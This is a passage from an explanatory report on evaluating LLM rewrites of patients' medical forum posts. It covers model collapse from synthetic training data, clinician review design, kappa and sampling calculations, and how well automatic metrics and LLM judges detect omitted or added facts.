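A developer can take reuse further by training each new model on text that the previous one wrote. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, repeated this cycle four times. They first trained a model on real clinical text and had it write synthetic text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the synthetic text alone, had that copy write the next batch, and so on. In one experiment, starting with 790 clinical notes, they counted the different medical terms in each batch.

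| Text | Different medical terms | Compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 656 | – |
| First synthetic batch | 464 | 71% |
| Second | 379 | 82% |
| Third | 303 | 80% |
| Fourth | 222 | 73% |

The vocabulary shrank by 18% to 29% each time, with no sign of levelling off. A model trained on a limited sample underestimates how often rare words occur, and some of those words never appear in the text it writes. The next model has no examples of them to learn from. In another experiment, on chest X-ray reports, "mass", "nodule" and "fracture" had disappeared from the sample by the fourth batch, while common findings such as pneumonia remained.

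These experiments mainly used GPT-2, which dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. The team also tested Qwen3-8B, a much newer model, on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. This time the number of different words more than tripled, but much of the growth came from irrelevant text, and terms for types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who tracked only vocabulary size would have thought the text was getting richer.

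Most of these models wrote notes from scratch, with no particular patient to describe. Two other experiments are closer to rewriting because the model received real information about each patient. In both, the model still left some of that information out. In one, a model wrote discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and drugs. By the fourth round, the share of the patient's drugs mentioned in the instructions had fallen by 69%. In the other, a model wrote reports on real chest X-rays. Its rate of false all-clears rose from 13% to 40%, while its hallucination rate stayed near 20%.

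Some of the X-ray figures are hard to reconcile. In one analysis by He and colleagues, the model's detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell from 82% to 30%, but in another it rose from 34.2% to 95.2%. In the second analysis, the model also classed 95.2% of the images as normal. The software may have counted phrases such as "no pneumothorax" as detections.

Keeping some real reports in the training data helped greatly on one measure, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. The team retrained GPT-2 on 5,000 X-ray reports per round, varying the share of real ones. Perplexity started at about 5. After four rounds, it had risen to 211.5 with only synthetic reports, but to just 8.2 when a quarter were real and 6.2 when three-quarters were. Adding more synthetic reports instead made the results worse.

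The team also filtered the reports, keeping the synthetic ones that most resembled real ones and favouring real ones that were unusual, which protects rare findings. When a quarter of the reports were real, filtering raised the number of different words in the model's output from 43 to 93. But the real reports contained several thousand different words, and the purely synthetic condition ended with 62, more than the unfiltered mixture. The abstract's conclusion that mixing and filtering "effectively preserves diversity" is therefore too strong for text, at least with so little real data.

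The experiment is also much harsher than one round of rewriting. In its main condition, each new model learned only from synthetic text, and He and colleagues describe their set-up as accelerated. A model that refines a patient's post still receives that patient's own words, and it doesn't learn from its previous rewrites unless somebody trains it on them. The drop from 656 terms to 222 therefore doesn't predict how much such a pipeline would lose. The closest real equivalent would be a clinic that stored only refined posts, deleted the originals and later trained its next model on those refined posts.

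## How can clinicians check rewritten text?

Clinicians need the original post to check a rewritten one, because a fluent rewrite shows no gap where a fact is missing, and an invented symptom usually looks plausible. A developer with thousands of rewritten posts also has to decide how many posts to have checked, which ones, and how far to trust the checkers.

### How to set up a review

Reviewers need to see the rewrite side by side with the original, which should be in the language the patient used. A reviewer who had only the English translation of the post about the 65-year-old mother would not know that the Arabic might name two drugs instead of one.

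A doctor's summary is a poor substitute for the original when checking rewritten text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one, though a more lenient auditor would have found fewer. A reviewer who used such notes as the standard would miss any omission that the doctor had also made.

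Reviewers also shouldn't know which system wrote a text or see a post's severity label. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* compares an AI scribe's notes with doctors' notes. Its reviewers had the recording and transcript but saw the notes labelled only as "Model 1" and "Model 2". Such labels can't hide a recognisable style, and raters in the British study of simulated records could usually tell who had written a summary.

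Reviewers should record each error separately, with the relevant words from both texts, its type and its severity. For the gym-goer's refined post, a reviewer would record the missing muscle pain as an omission and "needs vitamins" as a distortion. In the summary, the added "kg" would count as a harmless hallucination. A single quality score would hide these differences. To find omissions, the reviewer can list the facts in the original before reading the rewrite, then look for each one. This would be slow for a hospital record but is manageable for a post with eleven facts.

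A severity scale needs written definitions. Fox and colleagues grade missing facts as critical, supporting or peripheral. When two language models graded facts without written definitions, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With definitions, it was 0.66, but the second test used a different pair of models and different facts, so the definitions may not explain the whole improvement. Two clinicians who applied the same definitions matched the models' grades in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

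At least two people should review each text independently, and the team should decide beforehand how to settle disagreements. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) averaged two doctors' scores but asked the doctors to look again whenever their scores differed by two or more points out of five. Other teams let a third person decide.

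The number of omissions counted can depend considerably on how many doctors must agree on each one. In the *OmitEHR* experiment, the count was about twice as high when one doctor's agreement was enough as when both had to agree. For suggestions from a competing program, the average was 3.32 omissions per summary if only one doctor had to agree and 0.68 if both did, nearly a fivefold difference. Reporting both counts lets readers see how much the result depends on the rule.

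### How many errors do reviewers catch?

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in text and asked doctors to review it. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors (wrong statements). Omissions were therefore no harder to catch, which is surprising given how much published omission counts vary.

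Detection rates were higher in other tasks. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews for *CARE*, clinicians who had the source text alongside the summary found 50.4% of the omissions. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which twelve radiologists found between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, with an average of 62%. Missing words are easier to notice than missing symptoms because they can leave a sentence that makes no sense, whereas a summary that omits a symptom still reads normally.

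Human reviewers miss some errors, so their counts are probably too low. If reviewers catch half of all omissions and report them in 6% of posts, the true share is nearer 12%. A second reviewer helps, because two people who each independently catch half would together catch 75%, though in practice both are likely to miss the same difficult omissions.

A developer can measure reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in the review batch. For example, if somebody removes a symptom from 40 rewrites and the reviewers notice 24 of the omissions, their catch rate is 60%, give or take 15 percentage points. Dividing the observed error rate by 0.6 then gives a rough estimate of the true error rate.

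Creating a deliberate omission should be easier in a post than in a consultation note, because a post usually mentions each symptom once. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, their checks confirmed only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

### What agreement between reviewers means

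Two reviewers can agree often just because most texts have no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the share of texts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here is a made-up example with 100 rewritten posts, in which reviewers A and B mark omissions and hallucinations separately.

| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
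|---|---|---|
| Both find an error | 20 | 1 |
| Only A finds one | 10 | 4 |
| Only B finds one | 10 | 4 |
| Neither finds one | 60 | 91 |
| Agreement (p₀) | 80% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance (pₑ) | 58% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.16 |

For omissions, each reviewer marks 30% of the posts. By chance, both would mark 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and neither would mark 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree on 58%. The reviewers agree more often about hallucinations, but kappa is much lower because almost all of that agreement is on posts where neither found any. When one reviewer did find a hallucination, the other usually had not.

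In an extreme case, Khan and colleagues' two reviewers gave identical scores for freedom from hallucination on 74.5% of notes, but kappa was 0. About 99% of all ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so chance alone would have produced nearly as much agreement. The researchers, several of whom work for the company that makes the scribe, argue that the plain percentages are more meaningful here. Kappa does behave oddly when scores barely vary, but a kappa of 0 also means that the scores can't be used to tell which notes were better, and the percentages don't solve that problem.

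A more useful measure of agreement on rare errors leaves out the posts in which neither reviewer found anything. It is twice the number of errors both reviewers found, divided by the sum of the numbers each found. In the example, this is 40/60, or 67%, for omissions and 2/10, or 20%, for hallucinations. *CARE* reports the same measure, as an F1 score, for two clinicians who marked omitted sentences. It was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for consultations.

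Clinicians may also disagree about whether a flagged error is real. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged errors flagged by an automated checker, and their agreement was low, at 0.24 on a measure similar to kappa.

### The PDSQI-9 scoring form

The Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) has nine items, eight of them scored from 1 to 5. The table gives shortened definitions from *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement. Like kappa, alpha is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

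| Item | A score of 1 means | A score of 5 means | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | No citations, or several wrong ones | Every statement has a correct citation, with the most relevant first | 0.77 |
| Accurate | Several major inventions or falsifications | Every statement traceable to the notes | 0.39 |
| Thorough | More than one pertinent omission | No pertinent or potentially pertinent omission | 0.42 |
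| Useful | Nothing relevant to the intended reader | Only relevant content, in the right detail | 0.35 |
| Organized | Wrong order and incoherent grouping | Logical order and grouping throughout | 0.40 |
| Comprehensible | Complex, unfamiliar wording | Plain wording familiar to the reader | 0.15 |
| Succinct | Wordy and repetitive throughout | Fewest possible words, no repetition | 0.66 |
| Synthesized | Wrong reasoning or wrong connections | Facts combined into a prioritised overview | 0.31 |
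| Stigmatizing language | Yes or no | Yes or no | – |

Nine specialists in medicine, software and data science agreed on the items over three rounds. Three language models then summarised the notes of 200 patients in Wisconsin and Illinois. Seven doctors completed 779 evaluations after a training session and three practice cases. An evaluation took about ten minutes, including reading roughly 3,000 words of notes. Junior and senior doctors gave similar scores.

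The headline reliability figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.867 out of 1, describes the average score of five doctors. A standard formula converts it into the reliability of one doctor's score:

0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) ≈ 0.57

The same conversion reduces the figures for accuracy and thoroughness from 0.79 to about 0.43 for a single reviewer. The average of two reviewers' scores would reach about 0.60. These lower figures are more realistic because few developers will have five doctors to review every post.

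The agreement figures may still overstate how much doctors would agree in ordinary use. Half of the summaries came from small models that the team had instructed to make mistakes, and raters agree more easily when some texts are obviously bad. The doctors agreed least about comprehensibility, on which no summary received a 1.

The PDSQI-9 was developed from the PDQI-9, a form for notes that doctors write themselves. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*, reported an intraclass correlation of 0.83, but from only nine notes. In a later study, two people rated each of 220 emergency department notes. Fox and colleagues point out that the correlation between the two raters' total scores was 0.07, which is almost no agreement. One rater gave a note 18 points out of 45, and the other gave the same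 note 41.

Those raters had no training in the PDQI-9 and spent two to four minutes on each note. The PDQI-9 also describes only an ideal note, whereas the PDSQI-9 defines each score. Either difference could explain why the PDSQI-9 did better, but the studies also used different notes and raters. Scores on the nine PDQI-9 items were still highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha 0.93). A high Cronbach's alpha, which both forms have, therefore doesn't show that different raters would give the same score.

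A list of individual errors is better than the PDSQI-9 for checking rewritten patients' posts. The PDSQI-9 combines hallucinations and distortions in one accuracy score. Its thoroughness score can't fall below 1, so a rewrite that loses two important facts scores the same as one that loses six. Inference also counts as good synthesis. In the form's own example, a high blood sugar result, a metformin prescription and a patient who doesn't follow dietary advice become "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence". This may help a doctor, but a disease classifier would receive the model's explanation as if the patient had given it.

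### How much can a sample prove?

Nobody will read every post in a training set of thousands. The calculation that gave a 3% limit for the 100 clean neurology notes works for a random sample of any size, n, and gives the highest error rate, p, still reasonably compatible with finding no errors:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if reviewers find no errors in 300 posts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 200 posts in a training set of 20,000. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would have to read 3,000 posts and find no errors.

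The number of notes read matters much more than the share of the total. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. A random sample of 356 would be almost as informative about 75,000 notes as about 7,545. The sample has to be random because doctors who choose which notes to evaluate may skip the long ones.

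If reviewers catch only a share s of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). When they find no errors in 300 posts, the limit on the error rate is 2% if they catch half of all errors and 3% if they catch a third. This limit applies only to the rewriter and prompt that produced the sample, so changing either requires a new review.

### Why a simple random sample misses the urgent cases

The overall error rate can be low even when the rate is high among the few posts where errors matter most. Suppose a training set has 6,000 posts, of which 60 mention a rare, urgent symptom (such as chest pain spreading to the arm), 540 describe other severe illness, and 5,400 are mild. The table compares a simple random sample of 300 with a stratified sample, which deliberately takes more posts from the small groups. The limits are the highest error rates compatible with finding no errors, assuming reviewers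 miss none.

| Group | Posts | Random sample | Limit | Stratified sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent symptom | 60 | 3 | 63% | 60 | 0% |
| Other severe | 540 | 27 | 10.5% | 120 | 2.5% |
| Mild | 5,400 | 270 | 1.1% | 120 | 2.5% |

With the random sample, the rewriter could have deleted the urgent symptom from more than half of the posts that mention it without the reviewers seeing a single case. The stratified sample includes all 60 of these posts, but its estimate for mild posts is slightly less precise.

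The developer has to search for the urgent symptom in the original posts, because a search of the rewrites would miss the cases where the rewriter deleted it. The search should also cover misspellings and everyday phrases, since patients may write "my arm feels heavy" rather than a medical term. A separate search for rewrites that mention the symptom when the original doesn't would find possible insertions.

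A stratified sample needs reweighting before it can give an overall error rate. If reviewers find errors in 6 of the 60 urgent posts, 6 of the 120 other severe posts and 1 of the 120 mild ones, the raw rate is 13 out of 300, or 4.3%. But urgent posts make up only 1% of the training set, other severe posts 9% and mild ones 90%:

0.01 × 10% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.83% ≈ 1.3%

The results should include the error rate overall and for each severity group, because a rewriter that makes more errors in severe posts can distort what the classifier learns. If the true error rates were 10% in severe posts and 5% in mild ones, reviewers would need about 430 posts of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At two minutes per post, each reviewer would need nearly 29 hours to read them all.

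### What clinicians cannot judge

A clinician can see that "a tendency to vomit" has become "nausea", but only the patient, or in this case the child who wrote the post, could say which was meant. The clinician may even prefer the medical term and not mark it as a change. A live service could show people the rewrite and ask whether it is right before passing it on, although some would probably approve a fluent text without noticing what was missing. There is usually nobody to ask about archived forum posts, so reviewers should be able to mark a meaning as uncertain instead of having to call it right or wrong.

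The disappointing results for experts' risk factors in the psychiatric readmission study suggest that clinicians also can't reliably tell which details a classifier needs. A developer can test an omission by putting the missing fact back into the rewrite and running the classifier again. If the label stays the same, the omission didn't affect that prediction, but it may still have mattered during training, where the same omission across hundreds of posts can teach the classifier to ignore the fact.

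A doctor would probably call the missing laxative in the mother's post a serious omission, but a classifier that sorts complaints by specialty might choose the same department with or without it.

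## Can automatic measures find what was added and what was lost?

Automatic measures detect additions fairly well but omissions poorly. Their advantage is that a program can check every post in a training set, while clinicians can check only a few hundred. The measures are calculated from the text alone, whereas some experiments evaluate a summary by the accuracy of a classifier trained on it.

A rewrite can add things or lose things, so describing its faithfulness takes two numbers:

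fact precision = facts in the rewrite that the source supports / all facts in the rewrite

fact recall = source facts that the rewrite keeps / all facts in the source

Llama 3's summary of the post about the 65-year-old mother contains five facts, and the post supports all of them, so its precision is 5/5, or 100%. The post contains eleven facts, and the summary leaves out six of them, so its recall is 5/11, or 45%. If Llama 3 had added a fever that the post doesn't mention, precision would have dropped to 5/6, or 83%, and recall would have stayed the same.

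A distortion lowers both precision and recall. The gym-goer's refined post contains seven facts, one of which (that he needs vitamins) is a changed version of what he wrote. Its precision is 6/7, or 86%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%.

Both numbers depend on how strictly someone counts. The entity list for the mother's post mentions diarrhoea and constipation but leaves out "at times". If a checker treats those two facts as lost, recall falls from 5/11 to 3/11. The formulas also give every fact the same weight, so leaving out the laxative lowers recall by the same amount as leaving out any other detail.

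### Shared words and similar words

ROUGE counts the words two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both. Researchers usually use it to compare a model's summary with one that a person wrote.

Automatic measures can fail badly when a summary gets a one-word negation wrong. One of the summaries that Zhang and colleagues examined reversed a doctor's statement that tests cannot detect pneumoconiosis early. In English, a correct summary might be "Tests cannot detect pneumoconiosis in the latent period".

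| Summary to be scored | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests can detect pneumoconiosis in the latent period | Reversed | 88% | 71% |
| Screening misses this dust disease until symptoms appear | Correct | 0% | 0% |

The false summary shares seven of its eight words with the correct one, while the true paraphrase shares none.

BERTScore looks for similar words instead of identical ones. A BERT-family model turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in its sentence. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This helps with paraphrases, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have similar numbers, but it is poor at detecting negation. Seven of the eight words in the reversed sentence still have almost perfect matches, and "can" and "cannot" also have similar numbers because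 they occur in similar contexts. If the seven words matched at 0.98 and the eighth at 0.80 (invented figures), the average would still be 0.96.

Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore is much use for detecting omissions. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) compared both scores with the number of facts missing from summaries of more than 100 conversations between patients and doctors. A useful measure would fall as omissions rose, giving a correlation near −1. For GPT-4's summaries, the correlations were between 0 and −0.13, and none was statistically significant. For summaries by the weaker GPT-3.5, they were between −0.20 and −0.34. The comparison slightly disadvantages ROUGE and BERTScore because the human-written notes also covered the end of each consultation, including the diagnosis, which the models had not seen.

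A developer who rewrites forum posts has a more basic problem, which is that nobody has written a reference summary of each post. The developer can compare the rewrite with the original post instead, but then an exact copy gets a perfect score and every deletion lowers the score, whether it removes a greeting or the name of a drug.

### Entailment models and question answering

An entailment model reads two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Given the source and a sentence from the rewrite, a good model should classify "tests can detect it" as contradicting "tests cannot detect it". But every sentence in the mother's summary follows from the post, so the summary would pass. To find omissions, the developer has to swap the texts and check whether each source sentence follows from the rewrite. Patients often put several facts in one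 sentence, and the result doesn't show which of them is missing.

Entailment scores can also match human ratings poorly. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small entailment model scored each sentence against the trial record, and one annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The average entailment score correlated with the overall ratings at 0.304 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). For unsupported claims, the most common fault, the correlation was close to zero (−0.058).

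Plausible inventions may have received normal scores simply because the entailment model gave low scores to nearly everything. The averages for the three summarising models ranged from 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1, so an invented sentence could hardly stand out. Williams suggests instead that a plausible invention gets a normal score because it doesn't contradict the record, but a sentence the record neither supports nor contradicts should get a low entailment score. Summaries in which the model detected more contradiction also received better ratings for balanced reporting, which seems backwards unless the paper reversed a scale without mentioning it. With 51 outputs and one annotator, whom the paper doesn't describe as a clinician, the study gives reason for caution about one small model but doesn't settle whether entailment works in general.

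Question-answering measures such as QuestEval generate questions from one text, answer them using both texts and compare the answers. Questions generated from the rewrite test for additions, and questions generated from the source test for omissions. For example, "What medicines has the mother taken?" has an answer in the post but none in the summary, which would reveal the loss. But the result depends on which questions are generated, and there may be none about how often she has diarrhoea. A badly chosen question can also miss a reversal. The answer to "Which disease did the patient ask about?" is "pneumoconiosis" whether the text says that tests can detect the disease or that they can't.

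These measures can disagree about the same system. Zhang and colleagues tested a training method meant to make summaries more faithful on 100 patients' questions, one of the few tests on patients' own text. For the BART model, the entailment measure SummaC rose from 0.406 to 0.464, QuestEval barely moved, from 0.3120 to 0.3127, and BERTScore fell slightly, from 0.751 to 0.749. A developer who reported only one of the three could therefore describe the method as a clear success, as useless or as mildly harmful.

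### Checking each statement against the record

Fact checkers split the rewrite into short statements and check each one. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for summaries of hospital stays. A language model breaks both the summary and the patient's record into statements. For each statement in the summary, a search program finds the most relevant statements in the record. An LLM judge decides whether these support the summary's statement, fail to support it or don't address it.

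In one example, VeriFact found support for 27 of the 30 statements in a summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The summary attributed his intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the notes, doctors intubated him for a procedure. It also mentioned vomiting, which wasn't in the retrieved notes, and a heart muscle disease for which the judge found no support. The judge checks statements only against the notes that the search returns, so it can reject a true statement when the search misses the right note.

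Splitting the text helps because a sentence can be partly right. Doctors' notes also contain fragments, questions and instructions that are neither true nor false. Chung and colleagues cut human-written summaries into sentences and found that 19.8% were not checkable statements. That share fell to 0.4% when a language model rephrased the text as atomic facts, although the rephrasing is also a rewrite and could introduce errors.

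To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling about 13,000 statements on 100 patients. Three clinicians labelled each statement, taking roughly two and a half minutes per verdict. The preprint reported that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on up to 92.7% of statements, and Fox and colleagues give the figure from the final publication as 93.2%. Clinicians agreed with one another on at most 88.5%, so the preprint concludes that VeriFact probably outperforms the average clinician.

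The 93.2% measures VeriFact's agreement with a majority vote of clinicians, while the 88.5% measures agreement between individual clinicians, so the two figures don't show that VeriFact does better than the clinicians. If every disagreement among three clinicians was a two-to-one split, two of the three possible pairs would disagree each time, and 88.5% agreement between pairs would mean a split on about 17% of statements. Each clinician would be the odd one out on a third of those, or just under 6%, and would agree with the majority about 94% of the time. This slightly overstates the clinicians' agreement, because their own votes count towards the majority, but it puts them level with VeriFact. The 93.2% is also the best result among many versions of the system. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the released data, which cover 54 of them.

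Agreement was much lower on the statements that mattered most, those that at least one clinician had marked "not supported". Clinicians agreed with one another on these only 31% to 34% of the time. Leaving out the statements that everybody accepted inevitably lowers the figure. But agreement of about a third is also what we would expect if one clinician typically objected and the other two did not, so even clinicians' judgements are an unreliable standard for possible hallucinations.

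Rare errors inflate overall agreement with LLM judges, just as they do between human reviewers. In *CliniCIRCA* (2026), two psychiatric clinicians checked an LLM judge's verdicts on events that another model had extracted from hospital notes. Only 3.96% of the events contained errors, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 96% of the time. The actual judge's published scores (a kappa of 0.655 and 98.6% agreement on correct events) imply agreement of about 97% overall, but only about two-thirds on the errors themselves when events that neither the clinicians nor the judge flagged are excluded.

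VeriFact and similar systems measure only precision, so omissions do not lower a summary's score. In VeriFact's test, the model-written summaries had a median length of 164 words, against 334 for those written by doctors.

### Can an LLM judge notice that a fact is missing?

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues released a benchmark of 500 pairs of consultation notes to test whether automatic measures can find added and lost information. Each pair contains a note they had corrected against the transcript and a copy in which they removed, added or altered one fact. Their main analysis used 495 pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with an addition or alteration.

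The judge, a model from OpenAI's GPT family, read the transcript and one note at a time. The researchers varied what they asked it to check, how it answered and how many times they asked. Their main measure, *paired discrimination*, is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the correct one. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Omitted facts | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
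|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the transcript | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support in the transcript | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support in the transcript | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support in the transcript | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
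| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across the eight designs, paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. As expected, a judge told to look only for unsupported statements missed omissions, but asking about completeness barely helped. In the yes-or-no versions, a judge asked about completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also about a third of the correct ones.

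The judge used in the commercial product of the researchers' own company, Composo, did no better, scoring 0.518 on omissions and 0.886 on additions and alterations. Its instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors", and it flagged 16.4% of the notes that had an omission. It flagged 13.1% when that line was deleted, and 25.6% in a version that told it to report omissions. Each of the three versions also flagged 12.1% of correct notes.

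Fox and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a judge can check an invented symptom against the transcript, whereas a missing one leaves nothing to look up. They cite AbsenceBench, an earlier experiment outside medicine, in which models found insertions far more reliably than deletions even with the original and edited documents side by side.

The results for the eight designs probably understate what a current model can do, because the researchers did not let the judge reason before answering. On a smaller set of 151 pairs, letting it reason at length raised one design's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A judge from Google's Gemini family scored 0.683 with one of the prompts, and flagged about 20% of the notes that had an omission and at most 3.6% of the correct ones. The Gemini model could not run without reasoning, which may explain the improvement. Both judges were still much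 better at finding additions than omissions.

### Listing the source facts first

The remedy is to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones, such as "does the note mention the allergy to clindamycin?" This amounts to measuring fact recall.

In *MED-OMIT*, an early measure of omissions, Schumacher and colleagues used GPT-4 to list the facts in a conversation, mark those missing from the summary and weight each one by its importance to the diagnosis. A critical omission counted as 1, an important one as 0.5 and any other as 0.1. In one example, a summary about a tired, dizzy woman left out five facts. Her low haemoglobin counted as 1 and her slightly reduced heart function as 0.5. A trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers and the absence of breathlessness counted as 0.1 each, for a total of 1.8.

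The method also gives a fact more weight if it is the only evidence of its kind for or against a possible diagnosis. If four facts point to inflammation, losing one matters little because a doctor can still infer inflammation from the other three. The mother's laxative would get more weight because nothing else in the post suggests that a medicine might be causing her diarrhoea. These weights are better than a plain count for evaluating a rewrite meant for a disease classifier, although they reflect GPT-4's assessment of what is relevant to a diagnosis, not what the classifier has learned to use.

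Three doctors checked 330 of these facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether the summary had omitted a fact, and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance grade and only had to change it if they disagreed. They judged the omissions without a suggested answer.

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on their benchmark. The first is a pipeline in which one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, another removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades the rest, and a third marks each fact as present or absent. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is absent. The second version is a single prompt that tells the judge to list the facts and then check them, with room to reason. A program that searches for better instructions wrote this prompt.

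| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes missing a critical fact flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The pipeline and the single prompt are both much better than the eight simple designs, but they miss most omissions. Suppose 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission like those in the benchmark. The pipeline would correctly flag 37 of them, wrongly flag 23 complete notes and miss 113. The single prompt would correctly flag 55, wrongly flag 53 and miss 95. The pipeline's flags are also quicker to check, because a reviewer knows which fact to look for.

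The benchmark may favour the pipeline, because the researchers built it by listing facts from transcripts, much as the pipeline does. To address this, they gave a doctor ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without revealing which system had given which verdict. The doctor agreed with the pipeline on all ten, which is encouraging, but the doctor was a co-author.

Giving a judge a list of facts improved its detection of omissions only slightly. When the researchers gave a simple judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact, using a similar list, gave 0.786.

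Averaging those verdicts into a recall score loses much of the information. Correct notes had an average recall of 95.3% and notes with an omission had 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes a note's score. In the smaller set of pairs, a cut-off on recall caught 7.6% of the omissions and the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%, both with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Recall is a good way to compare two rewriters over many texts, but it misses too many omissions to be a reliable check on whether a particular text is safe.

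A recall check also can't replace a precision check, because an invented fact doesn't reduce the number of source facts that a note keeps. The pipeline's recall score reached only 0.661 on added or altered facts, worse than any of the eight simple judges. The single prompt scored 0.978 on these facts, so it can check for both these errors and omissions, though less precisely for omissions.

### When the fact survives somewhere else

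Both methods fail when the main statement of a fact is missing but the note repeats the fact elsewhere. For example, a note may no longer record an examination finding under "Examination" but still refer to it when explaining the diagnosis. Of the 57 such notes in the benchmark, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same rate at which it flagged correct notes.

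Whether these are omissions is debatable, since a careful reader could still find the fact. Fox and colleagues reply that in 55 of the 61 cases they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading, where someone might not look for it. They suggest checking each section separately. For a classifier that reads the whole text, the objection that these are not omissions seems right, and the loss is probably small. Without these 57 notes, the pipeline's detection rate rises to 31% and the single prompt's to 44%.

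In the mother's refined post, Llama 3 listed two diseases under "Symptoms". Checking only whether each fact is present would also miss this error, although the wrong heading could mislead a classifier.

### From consultation notes to patients' posts

Nearly all these results come from consultation notes, hospital records or trial reports, not from patients' posts. Results differed greatly even between the benchmark and real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from the commercial scribes in their census, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the census had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2% respectively. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions, since the census used a strict standard. With a new cut-off chosen on these notes, the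 single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A cut-off set on notes would presumably need adjusting again for posts.

Posts should be easier to check in some ways. The whole text fits in one prompt, so the checker doesn't have to search a record. In a post with eleven facts, losing one lowers recall by nine percentage points, compared with less than three in a typical consultation. Patients also tend to mention a symptom only once, so deleting that mention usually removes the symptom completely. The single prompt did best on such complete removals, flagging 53.3% of them.

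Listing the facts is likely to be the harder part. In a test on 27 consultations, Fox and colleagues' extraction step recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the consultations' writers had listed. Patients' own writing is less tidy. When Xue and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to extract side effects from Reddit posts, it missed more than one in five. If the model that lists the facts omits "a tendency to vomit" because it is vague, and the rewriter drops the phrase for the same reason, measured recall will not fall. A developer can test for this by asking clinicians to list the facts in a sample of original posts and comparing their lists with the model's.

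## What reduces the loss?

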